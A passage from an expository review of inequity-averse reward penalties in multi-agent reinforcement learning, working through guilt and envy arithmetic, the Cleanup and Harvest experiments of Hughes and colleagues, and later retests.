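Here rⱼ(t) is the extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is set by the designer between 0 and 1. A reward that is k steps old counts for (γλ)ᵏ of its original value. With λ = 0, only the current step counts. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, a reward loses half its weight in about 20 steps. With these values, Ann's guilt falls to less than a fifth of what it would be if Bob never ate, so smoothing reduces the false alarms but doesn't remove them.

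*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) gives the same reason for comparing averages over time. It also tests an alternative that compares the rewards agents expect to receive soon.

The reward that agent i trains on is its extrinsic reward minus the two penalties, both computed from smoothed rewards:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

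The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The guilt term in the 2018 paper has a misprint that gives both smoothed rewards the index j, which would compare each agent j with itself. Demir and colleagues print the version above, as do Mohamed and colleagues.

The next table traces three invented agents over four steps, with γλ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Ann eats at steps 1 and 2, Bob eats at step 3, and Cleo cleans the river throughout.

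| Step | Who eats | Smoothed rewards (Ann, Bob, Cleo) | Training rewards (Ann, Bob, Cleo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0.80, −0.50, −0.50 |
| 2 | Ann | 1.90, 0, 0 | 0.62, −0.95, −0.95 |
| 3 | Bob | 1.71, 1.00, 0 | −0.24, 0.55, −1.36 |
| 4 | Nobody | 1.54, 0.90, 0 | −0.22, −0.41, −1.22 |

At step 3, Bob is 0.71 behind Ann and 1 ahead of Cleo. He gains 1 for the apple and loses 1 × 0.71/2 to envy and 0.2 × 1/2 to guilt, which leaves 0.55. Nothing happens in the game at step 4, but all three agents lose reward because the gaps from earlier steps have only partly faded. Cleo, who makes the apples possible, has lost about 4 points in four steps.

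Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe all agents' smoothed rewards at each step. Each agent sees only 15 × 15 cells, so it could not otherwise tell how far ahead or behind it was, and the same scene could bring very different training rewards for no reason the agent could see. But the game itself does not provide this information. Mohamed and colleagues object that a reward is a private signal, and that makers of rival self-driving cars, for example, would have no reason to share it. Demir and colleagues also criticise the need for constant access to everyone's rewards.

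### What an apple costs a guilty agent

Since a gap in smoothed reward lasts for many steps, an agent pays for the same apple many times. None of the papers works out the total, but it follows from the two formulas. Suppose that an agent is ahead of everyone, and stays ahead, when it eats one more apple. After k steps the apple still adds (γλ)ᵏ to its smoothed reward, and so adds β(γλ)ᵏ to its guilt penalty. The agent discounts that penalty by γᵏ. The whole cost of the apple is therefore

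β + β(γ²λ) + β(γ²λ)² + … = β/(1 − γ²λ)

This sum is the effective weight of guilt, which the agent must weigh against the 1 point it gets for the apple. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, the sum is 22.5β. At β = 0.05, taking the apple earns 1 point but adds a guilt penalty of 1.13, so the agent does better by leaving it. A weight of 0.05 looks negligible next to the human estimates, but here it has the same effect as a weight above 1, the upper limit in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

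The result depends heavily on λ. Hughes and colleagues report their strongest results for α = 5 and β = 0.05, but they call λ a hyperparameter and give no value for it. In later work using the penalty, Demir and colleagues set λ to 0.9, and *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) set it to 0.95 for its inequity-averse comparison agents in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, used a total decay factor of 0.975 per step in Cleanup and Harvest. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.985 when γ = 0.99, the value assumed throughout the table.

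| λ | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Effective weight of guilt | Cost of an apple at β = 0.05 | β above which eating no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 8.5β | 0.42 | 0.118 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 14.5β | 0.73 | 0.069 |
| 0.975 | 20 | 22.5β | 1.13 | 0.044 |
| 0.985 | 27 | 28.8β | 1.44 | 0.035 |

Two studies that both use β = 0.05 can therefore be testing agents with different incentives. The guilt penalty is less than half the value of an apple at λ = 0.9 but more than its full value at λ = 0.985, which gives the agent a reason to stop eating.

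In a group of five, an agent that is ahead of three others and far behind the fourth incurs only three quarters of the guilt penalty, or 0.84 at λ = 0.975, so it still gains by eating. At these settings, only an agent that is ahead of all the others has a reason to stop eating.

A guilty agent can also reduce its penalty by helping others to eat. If it is ahead of all four others, each apple that one of them eats is worth β/4 times 22.5 to it, or 0.28 points. Cleaning the river can therefore benefit the agent, since it produces apples for everyone. Hughes and colleagues argue that a guilty agent will quickly learn to clean by trial and error, because cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty.

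This is doubtful, because an agent can also reduce the penalty by not eating, which requires no walk to the river and no wait for apples to grow. Results from Mohamed and colleagues suggest that agents do this. With a strong guilt penalty, their agents stopped eating and harvested nothing in any tuning run, so the researchers used a weak one. Their explanation is that eating an apple makes an agent look much better off than one cleaning the river, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat too. A sum of past rewards doesn't include those future apples.

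### When envy makes firing worthwhile

The same arithmetic gives very different results for an envious agent with α = 5 and β = 0, again with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975. If the agent is behind everyone, eating an apple earns it 1 point from the game and reduces its envy penalty by 5 × 22.5 points, a total gain of about 114. An apple eaten by one of the four agents ahead of it lowers its total reward by about 28 points.

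| Event | Guilty agent (β = 0.05), ahead of all four others | Envious agent (α = 5), behind all four others |
|---|---|---|
| It eats an apple | −0.13 | +114 |
| One other agent eats an apple | +0.28 | −28 |

Envy therefore gives an agent no reason to leave apples unpicked in an orchard or to clean a river. An agent that has fallen behind gains more reward from taking the last apple in a patch than a selfish learner does, and it loses reward by cleaning if others eat most of the resulting apples. If envy helps a group, it must do so through agents' use of the fining beam.

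To find when firing benefits the agent, suppose that each of the four others is g apples ahead in smoothed reward. The agent's envy penalty is then 5g per step. If it fires and hits one of them, it loses 1 point, which puts it g + 1 behind the other three. The target loses 50 points and drops far below the agent, so it no longer contributes to the penalty, which becomes (5/4) × 3(g + 1).

- Without firing, the penalty is 5g.
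- With firing, it is 3.75g + 3.75, plus a single payment of 1 for the shot.

If nobody earns anything afterwards, all the gaps fade at the same rate, so the shooter benefits from the reduction for as long as the gaps last. Its total gain is 22.5 × (1.25g − 3.75) − 1, which is positive when g is above 3.04. An agent that counted only the current step's reward would need g to be above 3.8 to gain from shooting.

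The threshold hardly depends on how envious the agent is. With N agents it is

g > (N − 2) + (N − 1)(1 − γ²λ)/α

For five agents and α = 5, the second term is only 0.04. With the average human α of 0.467, the threshold would still be only 3.4. Most of the threshold comes from the first term, because a shot puts the shooter one point further behind every agent it did not hit. Under the lone-enforcer condition from the laboratory model, an α of 0.09 appeared to be enough to make fining worthwhile. In this calculation, an agent with that α also fires, but only when the others are about 5 apples ahead.

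A lead of 3 is small. With these settings, an agent has it if it eats about one more apple than another agent every nine or ten steps. If the target keeps eating at the same pace after the fine, it gets ahead of the shooter again after about 79 steps, and the shooter then has a reason to fire again. The group loses 51 points with each hit.

The threshold also depends on the other agents' scores. If only one agent is ahead of the shooter and the remaining three are well behind, losing a point doesn't put the shooter behind any of those three, so firing becomes worthwhile as soon as the leader is 0.04 apples ahead. Adding guilt with β = 0.05 to the original example raises the threshold from 3.04 to about 3.5, because a successful shot leaves the shooter far ahead of its target.

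Being fined is far worse for an envious agent than for a selfish one. A selfish learner loses 50 points. An agent with α = 5 that was level with the others also falls about 50 points behind them, and the resulting envy adds about 5,600 points to its loss. An envious agent therefore has a strong reason to avoid fines, but also to lower the others' rewards once it has been fined. In Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with the envy penalty and access to everyone's true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

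### The Schelling diagram argument

These calculations take the behaviour of the other agents as given. Hughes and colleagues used the two curves of a Schelling diagram to examine whether a whole group would settle on cooperation. The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defection curve is higher, because a player gains by switching to defection, and tends to rise where the cooperation curve is higher.

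In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection curve is always higher, so both players defect in the only equilibrium. In Chicken, defecting is better against a cooperator and cooperating is better against a defector, so exactly one player cooperates in equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, it pays to do what the other player does, so there are two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect.

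The supplement to the 2018 paper uses a simple version of the diagram to argue that inequity aversion helps agents learn. The argument applies to a large group over a short stretch of play, before overuse or neglect has had any effect. A cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. The supplement uses α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the main text. Below, w is the weight of guilt and q is the share of the group that cooperates.

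The average payoff is d − (d − c)q, so a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)q. With guilt, a defector's payoff becomes

d − w(d − c)q

A cooperator is ahead of nobody and still gets c. Cooperating is therefore better when c > d − w(d − c)q, which simplifies to

wq > 1

Whatever the payoffs c and d, an agent that feels guilt does better by cooperating only if the guilt weight w is above 1 and the share of cooperators is above 1/w. With w = 2, more than half of the group must already be cooperating. Below that share, everyone does better by defecting, whether or not they feel guilt. Guilt thus turns the short-run dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt, in which the result depends on the initial share of cooperators.

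The condition fits the 1999 model, in which a player contributes alongside full contributors if β is above 1 − a, where a is what a contributor gets back from each unit given. A cleaner gets nothing back in the short run, so a is 0 and β must be above 1.

Taken literally, the argument predicts that the agents in the 2018 experiments fail, since their β of 0.05 is 20 times too small. Using the effective weight instead brings w to 1.13 at λ = 0.975. Cooperation then pays if at least 89% of the others cooperate, which in a group of five means all four. At λ = 0.9 or 0.95, w is below 1 and guilt is never enough to make cooperation pay. In the successful groups in the 2018 experiments, however, two of the five agents consistently did the cleaning. For cooperation to pay for an eater with two cleaners among its four companions, w would have to be above 2. The short-run model therefore doesn't explain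 why that division of labour was stable. Apples that grow later, which the model leaves out, presumably contributed.

For envy, the supplement assumes that cooperators fine defectors. Envy lowers a cooperator's payoff by an amount proportional to its distance from the average, and fines lower a defector's payoff by a larger amount, also proportional to that distance. If v_C and v_D are the two weights, the payoffs are

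- for a cooperator: c − v_C(d − c)(1 − q)
- for a defector: d − v_D(d − c)(1 − q)

Cooperating is better when (v_D − v_C)(1 − q) > 1. This holds only while there are enough defectors to cause a lot of envy and fining, which is the opposite of the pattern for guilt. If v_D − v_C is 4, for example, the group settles where three quarters cooperate, as in a large game of Chicken.

But v_D does not come from the envy formula. The supplement assumes that defectors are "especially targeted" because behaviour that avoids the policing agent may itself be cooperative, as in Harvest, and because agents that fine others may spare one another for fear of retaliation. The firing threshold, however, depends only on who is ahead, so defectors are fined only to the extent that they are ahead. An envious agent gains as much by hitting a careful harvester in a rich part of the orchard as by hitting one that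 has stripped a patch bare, provided that both have the same lead.

In the supplement, Hughes and colleagues also explain why each penalty should work in only one of the games. Guilt requires several cooperators at the start, and they say the earliest learning in Cleanup produces them. Envy requires defectors to punish, which they say are what agents first become in Harvest. The model implies neither starting point, so this explanation is an interpretation of the results, not a prediction.

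In the published NIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer first complained that the paper had no theoretical results and, after the authors' reply, was confused about why payoffs should be a linear function of the number of cooperators. The result doesn't depend on this linearity. If we replace c and d with any two curves C(q) and D(q), with defection always giving the higher short-run payoff, a defector's guilt is wq(D − C), and the condition is still wq > 1. The condition for envy is also unchanged. The restriction to short-run payoffs and the assumption about who gets fined are much weaker points in the argument.

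### Why the penalties change the game

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, and usually they want the agent to end up with the same behaviour that the original reward called for. There is one form of extra reward that guarantees this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the game, and pays the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when it moves from state s to state s′. This is potential-based reward shaping.

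Suppose Φ is 1 while an agent in Cleanup stands at the river and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 when it arrives, loses 0.01 for every step it stays and loses 1 when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel exactly after discounting. The bonus might lead an untrained agent to explore the river sooner, but it cannot make cleaning more worthwhile.

The general proof works the same way. In the discounted sum of the payments, each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's choices do not affect that number, so the ranking of its policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a single agent in 1999, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to several agents in 2011,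 showing that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that this is true however many agents receive the extra reward.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse as well. For any extra reward on moves between states that does not have this form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. That leaves open whether the equilibria change in a particular game, but for inequity aversion an example is easy to find. Give both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this account a β of 0.5 and no envy. A player who exploits a cooperator is 4 points ahead and now gets 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2:

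| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann now does better by cooperating too, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. This happens for any β above 0.25. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because guilt removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator (greed) but not the risk of being exploited (fear). The Prisoner's Dilemma has therefore become a Stag Hunt.

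*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that rewarding agents for another agent's success changes the game they are playing. If each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the new game.

The inequity penalties are not potential-based shaping, because an agent is penalized for being ahead at every step while the gap lasts and receives no offsetting reward when it closes. A potential-based version could use the negative of the current penalty as the potential, with the smoothed rewards counted as part of the state. An agent that ate an apple while ahead would then lose slightly less than β at once and regain it over the following steps as the gap faded, so the discounted total penalty would be zero instead of 22.5β.

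Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion partly as a remedy for slow learning, an "early warning system" that penalises defection long before its consequences arrive. The timing supports this description. With λ = 0.975, half of the discounted guilt for an apple arrives within about 15 steps, whereas stripping a patch in Harvest may leave the group with fewer apples for hundreds of steps. But the penalty also changes which behaviour gives an agent the most reward, so even an agent that learned perfectly would act differently because of it. If a group with the penalty earns more than a group of selfish learners, either effect could be responsible. Comparing the penalty with its refunded version would help to separate the two effects, since the refunded version also gives an early warning but leaves the incentives unchanged.

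## The 2018 experiments with inequity-averse agents

A learning agent has to discover how to cooperate, even if a penalty makes cooperation worthwhile in theory. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with either envy or guilt in Cleanup and Harvest, and compared them with groups of selfish learners. Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy helped only in Harvest. An early version of the paper had a bolder title, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), while the published title refers only to improved cooperation.

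### How the agents trained

All the agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a widely used algorithm at the time. An A3C agent has a policy and a forecast of the total future reward from its current situation. After an action, the algorithm adds up the rewards of the next k steps, uses the forecast for everything later, and compares the total with the forecast from before the action. Actions that lead to a higher total than forecast become more likely.

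Each agent had 24 copies, which played in separate instances of the game and pooled what they learned. The copies give an agent more varied experience, but they all belong to a single training run. The text doesn't give the number of runs for each kind of group, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on luck.

The researchers also varied how many of the five agents had a penalty. They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. This α is more than ten times the average estimate for people. Picking the best-performing weights favours the inequity-averse agents in the comparison, since selfish learners have no such weights to adjust.

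The experiments compared inequity-averse agents only with selfish learners, not with agents trained on the group's total reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a similar comparison, using agents that received their own reward plus a share of everyone else's. These agents earned more than selfish learners in both games, but their earnings were very unequal. In Cleanup, every group that earned more than 20 points had at least one member that earned nothing or lost points. A direct comparison with guilt-averse agents would have shown whether guilt avoids this problem.

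### Three games with a button

The simplest experiments used two players and imitated the dictator game, in which most people give away between 10% and 50% of the money. Hughes and colleagues put the players in separate rooms, where each could collect apples but could affect the other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What it does | Which agents pressed it |
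|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Left player | Moves all uneaten apples to the right room | Guilt-averse |
| Give | Twice as many on the left | Left player | Adds apples to the right room at no cost to the left player | Guilt-averse |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Right player | Removes all uneaten apples from the left room | Envy-averse |

A selfish player gains nothing by pressing the button in any of these games, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly.

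Suppose there are 10 apples on the left and 5 on the right in Take. If both players eat everything, the 1999 formula with α = 5 gives the right player a utility of 5 − 5 × 5 = −20. Pressing the button immediately raises this to 5, although the right player still gets only 5 apples and the pair's total falls from 15 to 5.

In Dictate, the left player sets the split by choosing when to press the button. With 10 apples, eating five and then pressing divides them equally. A player that compared only the final payoffs would need a β above 0.5 to do this. If the agents had the same β of 0.05 as in the larger games, they could have had a reason to press only because the penalty counts the same gap at many successive steps. According to the text, guilt-averse agents pressed significantly more often than selfish learners. It doesn't give the number of apples they had eaten by then, so their splits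 can't be compared with the 10% to 50% that people give.

These games confirm that A3C agents respond to the penalties in the intended direction. They are weak evidence that the model captures human motives, because the designers built the motive into the reward.

### Guilt in Cleanup

Groups of five guilt-averse agents solved Cleanup without fining one another. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large collective return. Two cleaners can keep the river stable if each clears one cell every four steps. Groups of selfish learners did not reach a good outcome.

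Hughes and colleagues present these results as learning curves and give no final scores in the text. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* reports a collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for their inequity-averse agents, compared with 89 and 485 for its own selfish learners. By these figures, inequity aversion tripled the reward in Cleanup and raised it by about half in Harvest, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different papers. The table also doesn't specify which penalty the inequity-averse agents had, though it was presumably guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

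Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup, whether measured by the collective return, the number of waste cells that agents cleaned or the equality of their earnings.

Guilt works only if enough agents in the group have it, but the paper is inconsistent about how many are needed. According to one passage, "a large proportion" of the group must be guilt-averse, and according to another, the whole group must be. The difference matters because a group that can tolerate one selfish member is much more useful than one that cannot.

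### Envy and fines in Harvest

In Harvest, five guilt-averse agents did only slightly better than selfish learners in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Envy improved all three much more. One envy-averse agent among four selfish learners was enough for this improvement, because it fined agents that overharvested.

Hughes and colleagues explain that selfish agents learn from the fines to harvest less, much as a single envious enforcer can make selfish players contribute in the laboratory model.

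Harvest becomes easier when fewer agents are eating apples. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* describes runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's reward was very high as a result. An envious agent might have a similar effect if it spends its time chasing others, or if the others learn to keep away from it and miss apples as a result. The orchard would then recover even though no agent had learned to spare the last apples in a patch.

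Individual earnings would help separate these explanations. A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked for the payoffs of each type of agent in mixed groups, but the published text doesn't include them.

Runs with an idle agent also affect the comparison with selfish learners. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* excludes such runs and says that Hughes and colleagues did the same. The rule is sensible, since a group shouldn't get credit for a member that failed to learn, but the 2018 paper doesn't mention it or say how many runs were excluded. If idle agents were more common among selfish learners, excluding those runs lowered the baseline and made envy look more effective.

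Despite the improvement, the group lost so much reward to fines that Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation "grossly inefficient". The collective return is the number of apples eaten minus 51 points for each hit. The next table applies this formula to the score of 750, assumed to be the group's total for an episode, using invented numbers of hits.

| Hits per episode | Apples the group must eat to end with 750 points | Share of the harvest lost to fines |
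|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0% |
| 5 | 1,005 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,260 | 40% |
| 20 | 1,770 | 58% |

Even 10 hits in 1,000 steps would cancel out two fifths of the group's harvest. The number of apples eaten therefore shows how well the agents preserved the orchard, and the collective return shows whether they gained from doing so. The envious groups improved on both measures, but much less on collective return. Hughes and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments also waste a lot of money on punishment.

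### Why each penalty helped in one game

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. They argue that in Cleanup, guilt is a clear signal to clean, while fining an eater may push it to try something new but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" describes guilt as a noisy signal in Harvest because it depends on the quickly changing arrangement of the apples. An agent in a dense part of the orchard can eat a lot without doing any damage and still feel guilty. Another agent can eat the last apple in a patch and feel no guilt because it has earned less than the others. Fines, by contrast, discourage overharvesting "at precisely the correct time and place".

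The explanation of guilt is convincing, but the same objection applies to envy, since an envious agent gains by fining anyone who is far enough ahead, whether or not they have damaged the orchard. Fines could still reduce total harvesting, and in Harvest that might be enough to explain the benefit, even if the fines didn't target the agents who did the damage.

The paper concludes more generally that guilt is particularly effective in public goods dilemmas and envy in commons dilemmas. However, it tested only one game of each kind, and the two games differ in other ways. Cleanup starts with no apples, while Harvest starts with many. Agents in Cleanup have to clean far from the apples, while those in Harvest all share one area. Any of these differences could explain why a penalty helped in one game but not the other. A second public goods game that started with plenty of apples would have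 been a useful check.

The results may also depend on the algorithm. Selfish A3C learners may fail because of the incentives or because of how A3C explores. A different algorithm might do better without any penalty, or fail to discover cleaning even with one. One team designed the games and agents and ran all the experiments. Its results show that each penalty can, in at least one game, produce cooperation that selfish A3C learners don't achieve. Later studies tested whether this holds for other games and algorithms, and some failed to match the results.

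### What happens when the penalty arrives late

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters by delaying it until some time after the inequality that caused it. With this delay, guilt no longer improved the collective return in Cleanup. In Harvest, delayed envy penalties no longer led to effective policing, which the researchers measured by the number of apples eaten.

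Hughes et al. (2018) conclude that inequity aversion works largely by improving temporal credit assignment, or connecting an action with its later consequences. On this reading, a late penalty fails because it doesn't give agents an early warning of long-term harm.

The experiment rules out some explanations. If the penalties helped only by making training noisier, which kept the agents exploring, a delay should have made little difference. But a late penalty would probably fail however it discouraged eating. Even if guilt simply made eating less rewarding and had nothing to do with long-term harm, the agent would still have to learn that eating caused the penalty, which is difficult if the penalty arrives while the agent is doing something else.

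Experiments outside social dilemmas show the same problem. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) delayed the rewards of single agents in tasks where the delay does not change the best policy. In one task, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and must identify which of eight intervals contains it. Longer delays worsened performance. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, performance did not decline steadily with longer delays, so the damage depends on the task.

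Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined how delayed rewards harm learning. Two agents had to reach their targets on a small grid, and their rewards arrived several steps late. A standard learning algorithm credited each reward to whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived. The last rewards, including the one for reaching the goal, were still pending when the episode ended, so the agents never learned from them. When the researchers stored each step until its reward arrived and delivered the pending rewards at the end of the episode, the agents learned as well as they had without a delay.

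In A3C, a penalty that arrives more than k steps after an action can affect what the agent learns about that action only through its forecast of future rewards, which depends on what the agent can see. Agents in the 2018 experiments saw everyone's current smoothed rewards, but a late penalty reflects an earlier state of the game. The penalty may therefore have looked almost random to the agent, unless the researchers also delayed the smoothed rewards it saw, which the text doesn't mention.

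A delay also weakens the incentive, because discounting multiplies a penalty that arrives D steps late by γᴰ. The paper doesn't give the length of the delay or the value of γ. The next table uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, as in the earlier calculations. The last column is for an envious agent equally far behind all four others.

| Delay in steps | Guilt cost of eating an apple (β = 0.05) | Lead at which an envious agent gains by firing (α = 5) |
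|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 3.04 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 3.10 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 3.27 |

An apple is worth 1 point, so after a delay of only 12 steps, guilt no longer gives an agent that is ahead of everyone a reason to stop eating. Even an agent that learned perfectly would behave differently. The loss of cooperation in Cleanup could therefore come from a weaker incentive rather than a problem with credit assignment. This explanation doesn't work for envy, because the delay hardly changes when firing is worthwhile, so the Harvest result is better evidence than the Cleanup result that the delay disrupted learning.

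Two further experiments would have made the interpretation more secure. The researchers could have multiplied the late penalty by 1/γᴰ, which would keep the incentive the same. If cooperation still failed, the cause would be a problem with learning. They could also have paired each late penalty with the step that caused it, as Sintes and colleagues did. This is harder with A3C because it learns from its current policy, and stored steps come from an older policy.

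The delay results support the conclusion that the penalties have to arrive soon after the behaviour they are meant to change, but neither experiment would show that the penalties signal long-term harm in particular. The penalties respond to a gap in earnings, and in Harvest a gap can open without any damage to the orchard.

### Exploitation, luck and the mix of agents

Hughes and colleagues expect their method to scale to complex games and large populations because it doesn't require training cooperating and defecting agents separately or modeling how other agents behave. They tested it with at most five agents, and they acknowledge three limitations.

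The guilt-averse agents are easy to exploit because a selfish learner in their group can eat the apples they produce or leave behind, with no penalty for being ahead. A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues suggested that guilt may be a bad idea whenever the designer controls only some of the agents. This would rule it out for many practical uses, such as traffic with cars from several manufacturers.

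The agents also compare past rewards without predicting future ones, which is a known problem in games with a lot of chance. Two agents in Harvest could follow exactly the same policy, and one could get ahead because apples happened to grow back near it. A guilt penalty would then lower that agent's reward, and the other would have a reason to fine it, although neither had behaved worse. Mohamed and colleagues later tried to correct for this by adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards to the comparison.

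Finally, the designer has to choose how many agents of each type to include. With selfish, guilt-averse and envy-averse agents, a group of five can have 21 different compositions. If the five players also have different roles or abilities, there are 243 ways to assign the types. Hughes and colleagues note that the choice matters most in games with unequal outcomes, and they expect that larger problems will need a hybrid approach. In their experiments, the best mix depended heavily on the game. One envy-averse agent was enough in Harvest, while in Cleanup most or all of the group had to be guilt-averse. A designer would therefore have to know which kind of dilemma the agents will face before choosing their rewards.

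## Retests by other groups and sensitivity to the weights

Several other groups have retrained inequity-averse agents since 2018, nearly always as a baseline for a method of their own. They had less reason to get the baseline working well than their own method, so a poor result for inequity aversion means little unless they also tuned its weights. Mohamed and colleagues tuned them in October 2026, which makes theirs the most informative retest.

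### Early comparisons

In 2020, *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* compared guilt-averse agents with agents that can reward one another. Two agents played Cleanup without a fining beam, in 50-step episodes on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 cells. The guilt-averse agents had α = 0 and β = 0.05 and saw everyone's smoothed rewards, as in the 2018 study.

Over five runs, the paying agents collected significantly more apples than the guilt-averse ones and nearly as many as a pair that maximised their joint reward. One paying agent specialised in cleaning, while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. The project's web page, *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, describes the guilt-averse agents as cooperating somewhat but not fully specialising.

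Guilt should be expected to do badly here. If one agent cleans and the other eats, the eater is far ahead, so guilt discourages the division of labour that earned the most on these maps. It was also too weak to stop free riding. With the λ of 0.95 used in this study, guilt subtracts at most 0.73 points when the leading agent eats an apple, so eating still gives it a net gain. The researchers tuned the learning rate and exploration for each method but left the guilt weight at its 2018 value.

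*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) reports less favourable results from five runs per method. In Cleanup with five agents, cooperation among inequity-averse agents rose and fell during training. In Harvest with ten agents, twice as many as in the 2018 experiments, the inequity-averse agents did not learn to cooperate.

### Adding altruism to fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tested whether agents do better if they also value other agents' rewards for their own sake. The paper has a 2022 conference format, but its authors posted it in July 2026. For two agents, their utility function is

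u = [s·R_self^ρ + (1 − s)·R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R_self and R_other are the discounted rewards that the two agents go on to earn. The weight s sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, so inequality doesn't matter in itself. (The paper assigns this role to ρ = 0, which appears to be a slip.) As ρ falls, the utility depends more and more on whichever agent has less.

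In Cleanup they used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which gives these utilities for four ways to divide 20 apples:

| Agent's own apples | Partner's apples | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 11.1 |

An agent with these weights strongly dislikes taking everything, but it prefers a moderate loss to an equal split because it values its partner's apples more than its own. It gains whenever its partner eats, whereas a guilt-averse agent gains from this only while it is ahead.

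The comparison used two agents, ten runs per method, and A2C, an algorithm closely related to the A3C used in the 2018 experiments. In the hard version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam fails half the time. Wei and colleagues counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans | Collective return per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
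| Own reward only | 0 runs | 10 runs | 0 runs | 120 |
| Group's average reward | 0 runs | 10 runs | 0 runs | 180 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 runs | 7 runs | 1 run | 140 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 runs | 1 run | 0 runs | 310 |

The difference was smaller with a reliable beam, when both agents cleaned in 3 of 10 inequity-averse runs and in 6 of 10 runs with the new utility.

Inequity aversion made earnings more equal than among selfish learners. But according to Wei and colleagues, this was mainly because the free rider left some apples for its partner, not because the pair cleaned more. Similarly, in their tests of the new utility, making the agents less selfish increased total cleaning, while making them care more about equality changed only how evenly they shared the work and the apples.

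In Harvest, inequity-averse agents scored 0.43 apples per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish learners and 0.72 for the new method. This is weak evidence because each score comes from a single run with the same random seed. The selfish learners' earnings were also almost perfectly equal (0.99 on the equality measure), so a penalty had little inequality to reduce.

The Cleanup comparison also has problems. Wei and colleagues searched for the best weights for their own method but don't state the weights of the inequity-averse agents. They also say those agents compare rewards from the previous time step. If they left out the smoothing, a guilt weight of 0.05 would subtract only 0.05 points per apple from an agent's reward, which is close to no penalty. One of the two selfish learners also cleaned in every run, so this two-agent game is much easier than the five-agent version.

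### A retest with tuned weights

Mohamed and colleagues trained independent learners with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much a policy can change in one update. They tried each setting in three runs and scored it by the average result minus the standard deviation, which favours settings that work reliably. They then trained the chosen setting from scratch in eight new runs and reported only those runs. All the agents in a group had the same kind of preference.

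They call their version with access to true rewards the agent of Hughes and colleagues, but the 2018 agents also observed everyone's smoothed rewards, while the policy in the retest sees only the map. Because the retest still uses the true rewards in the penalty, an agent may lose reward for being ahead without being able to tell that it is ahead.

#### Escape Room

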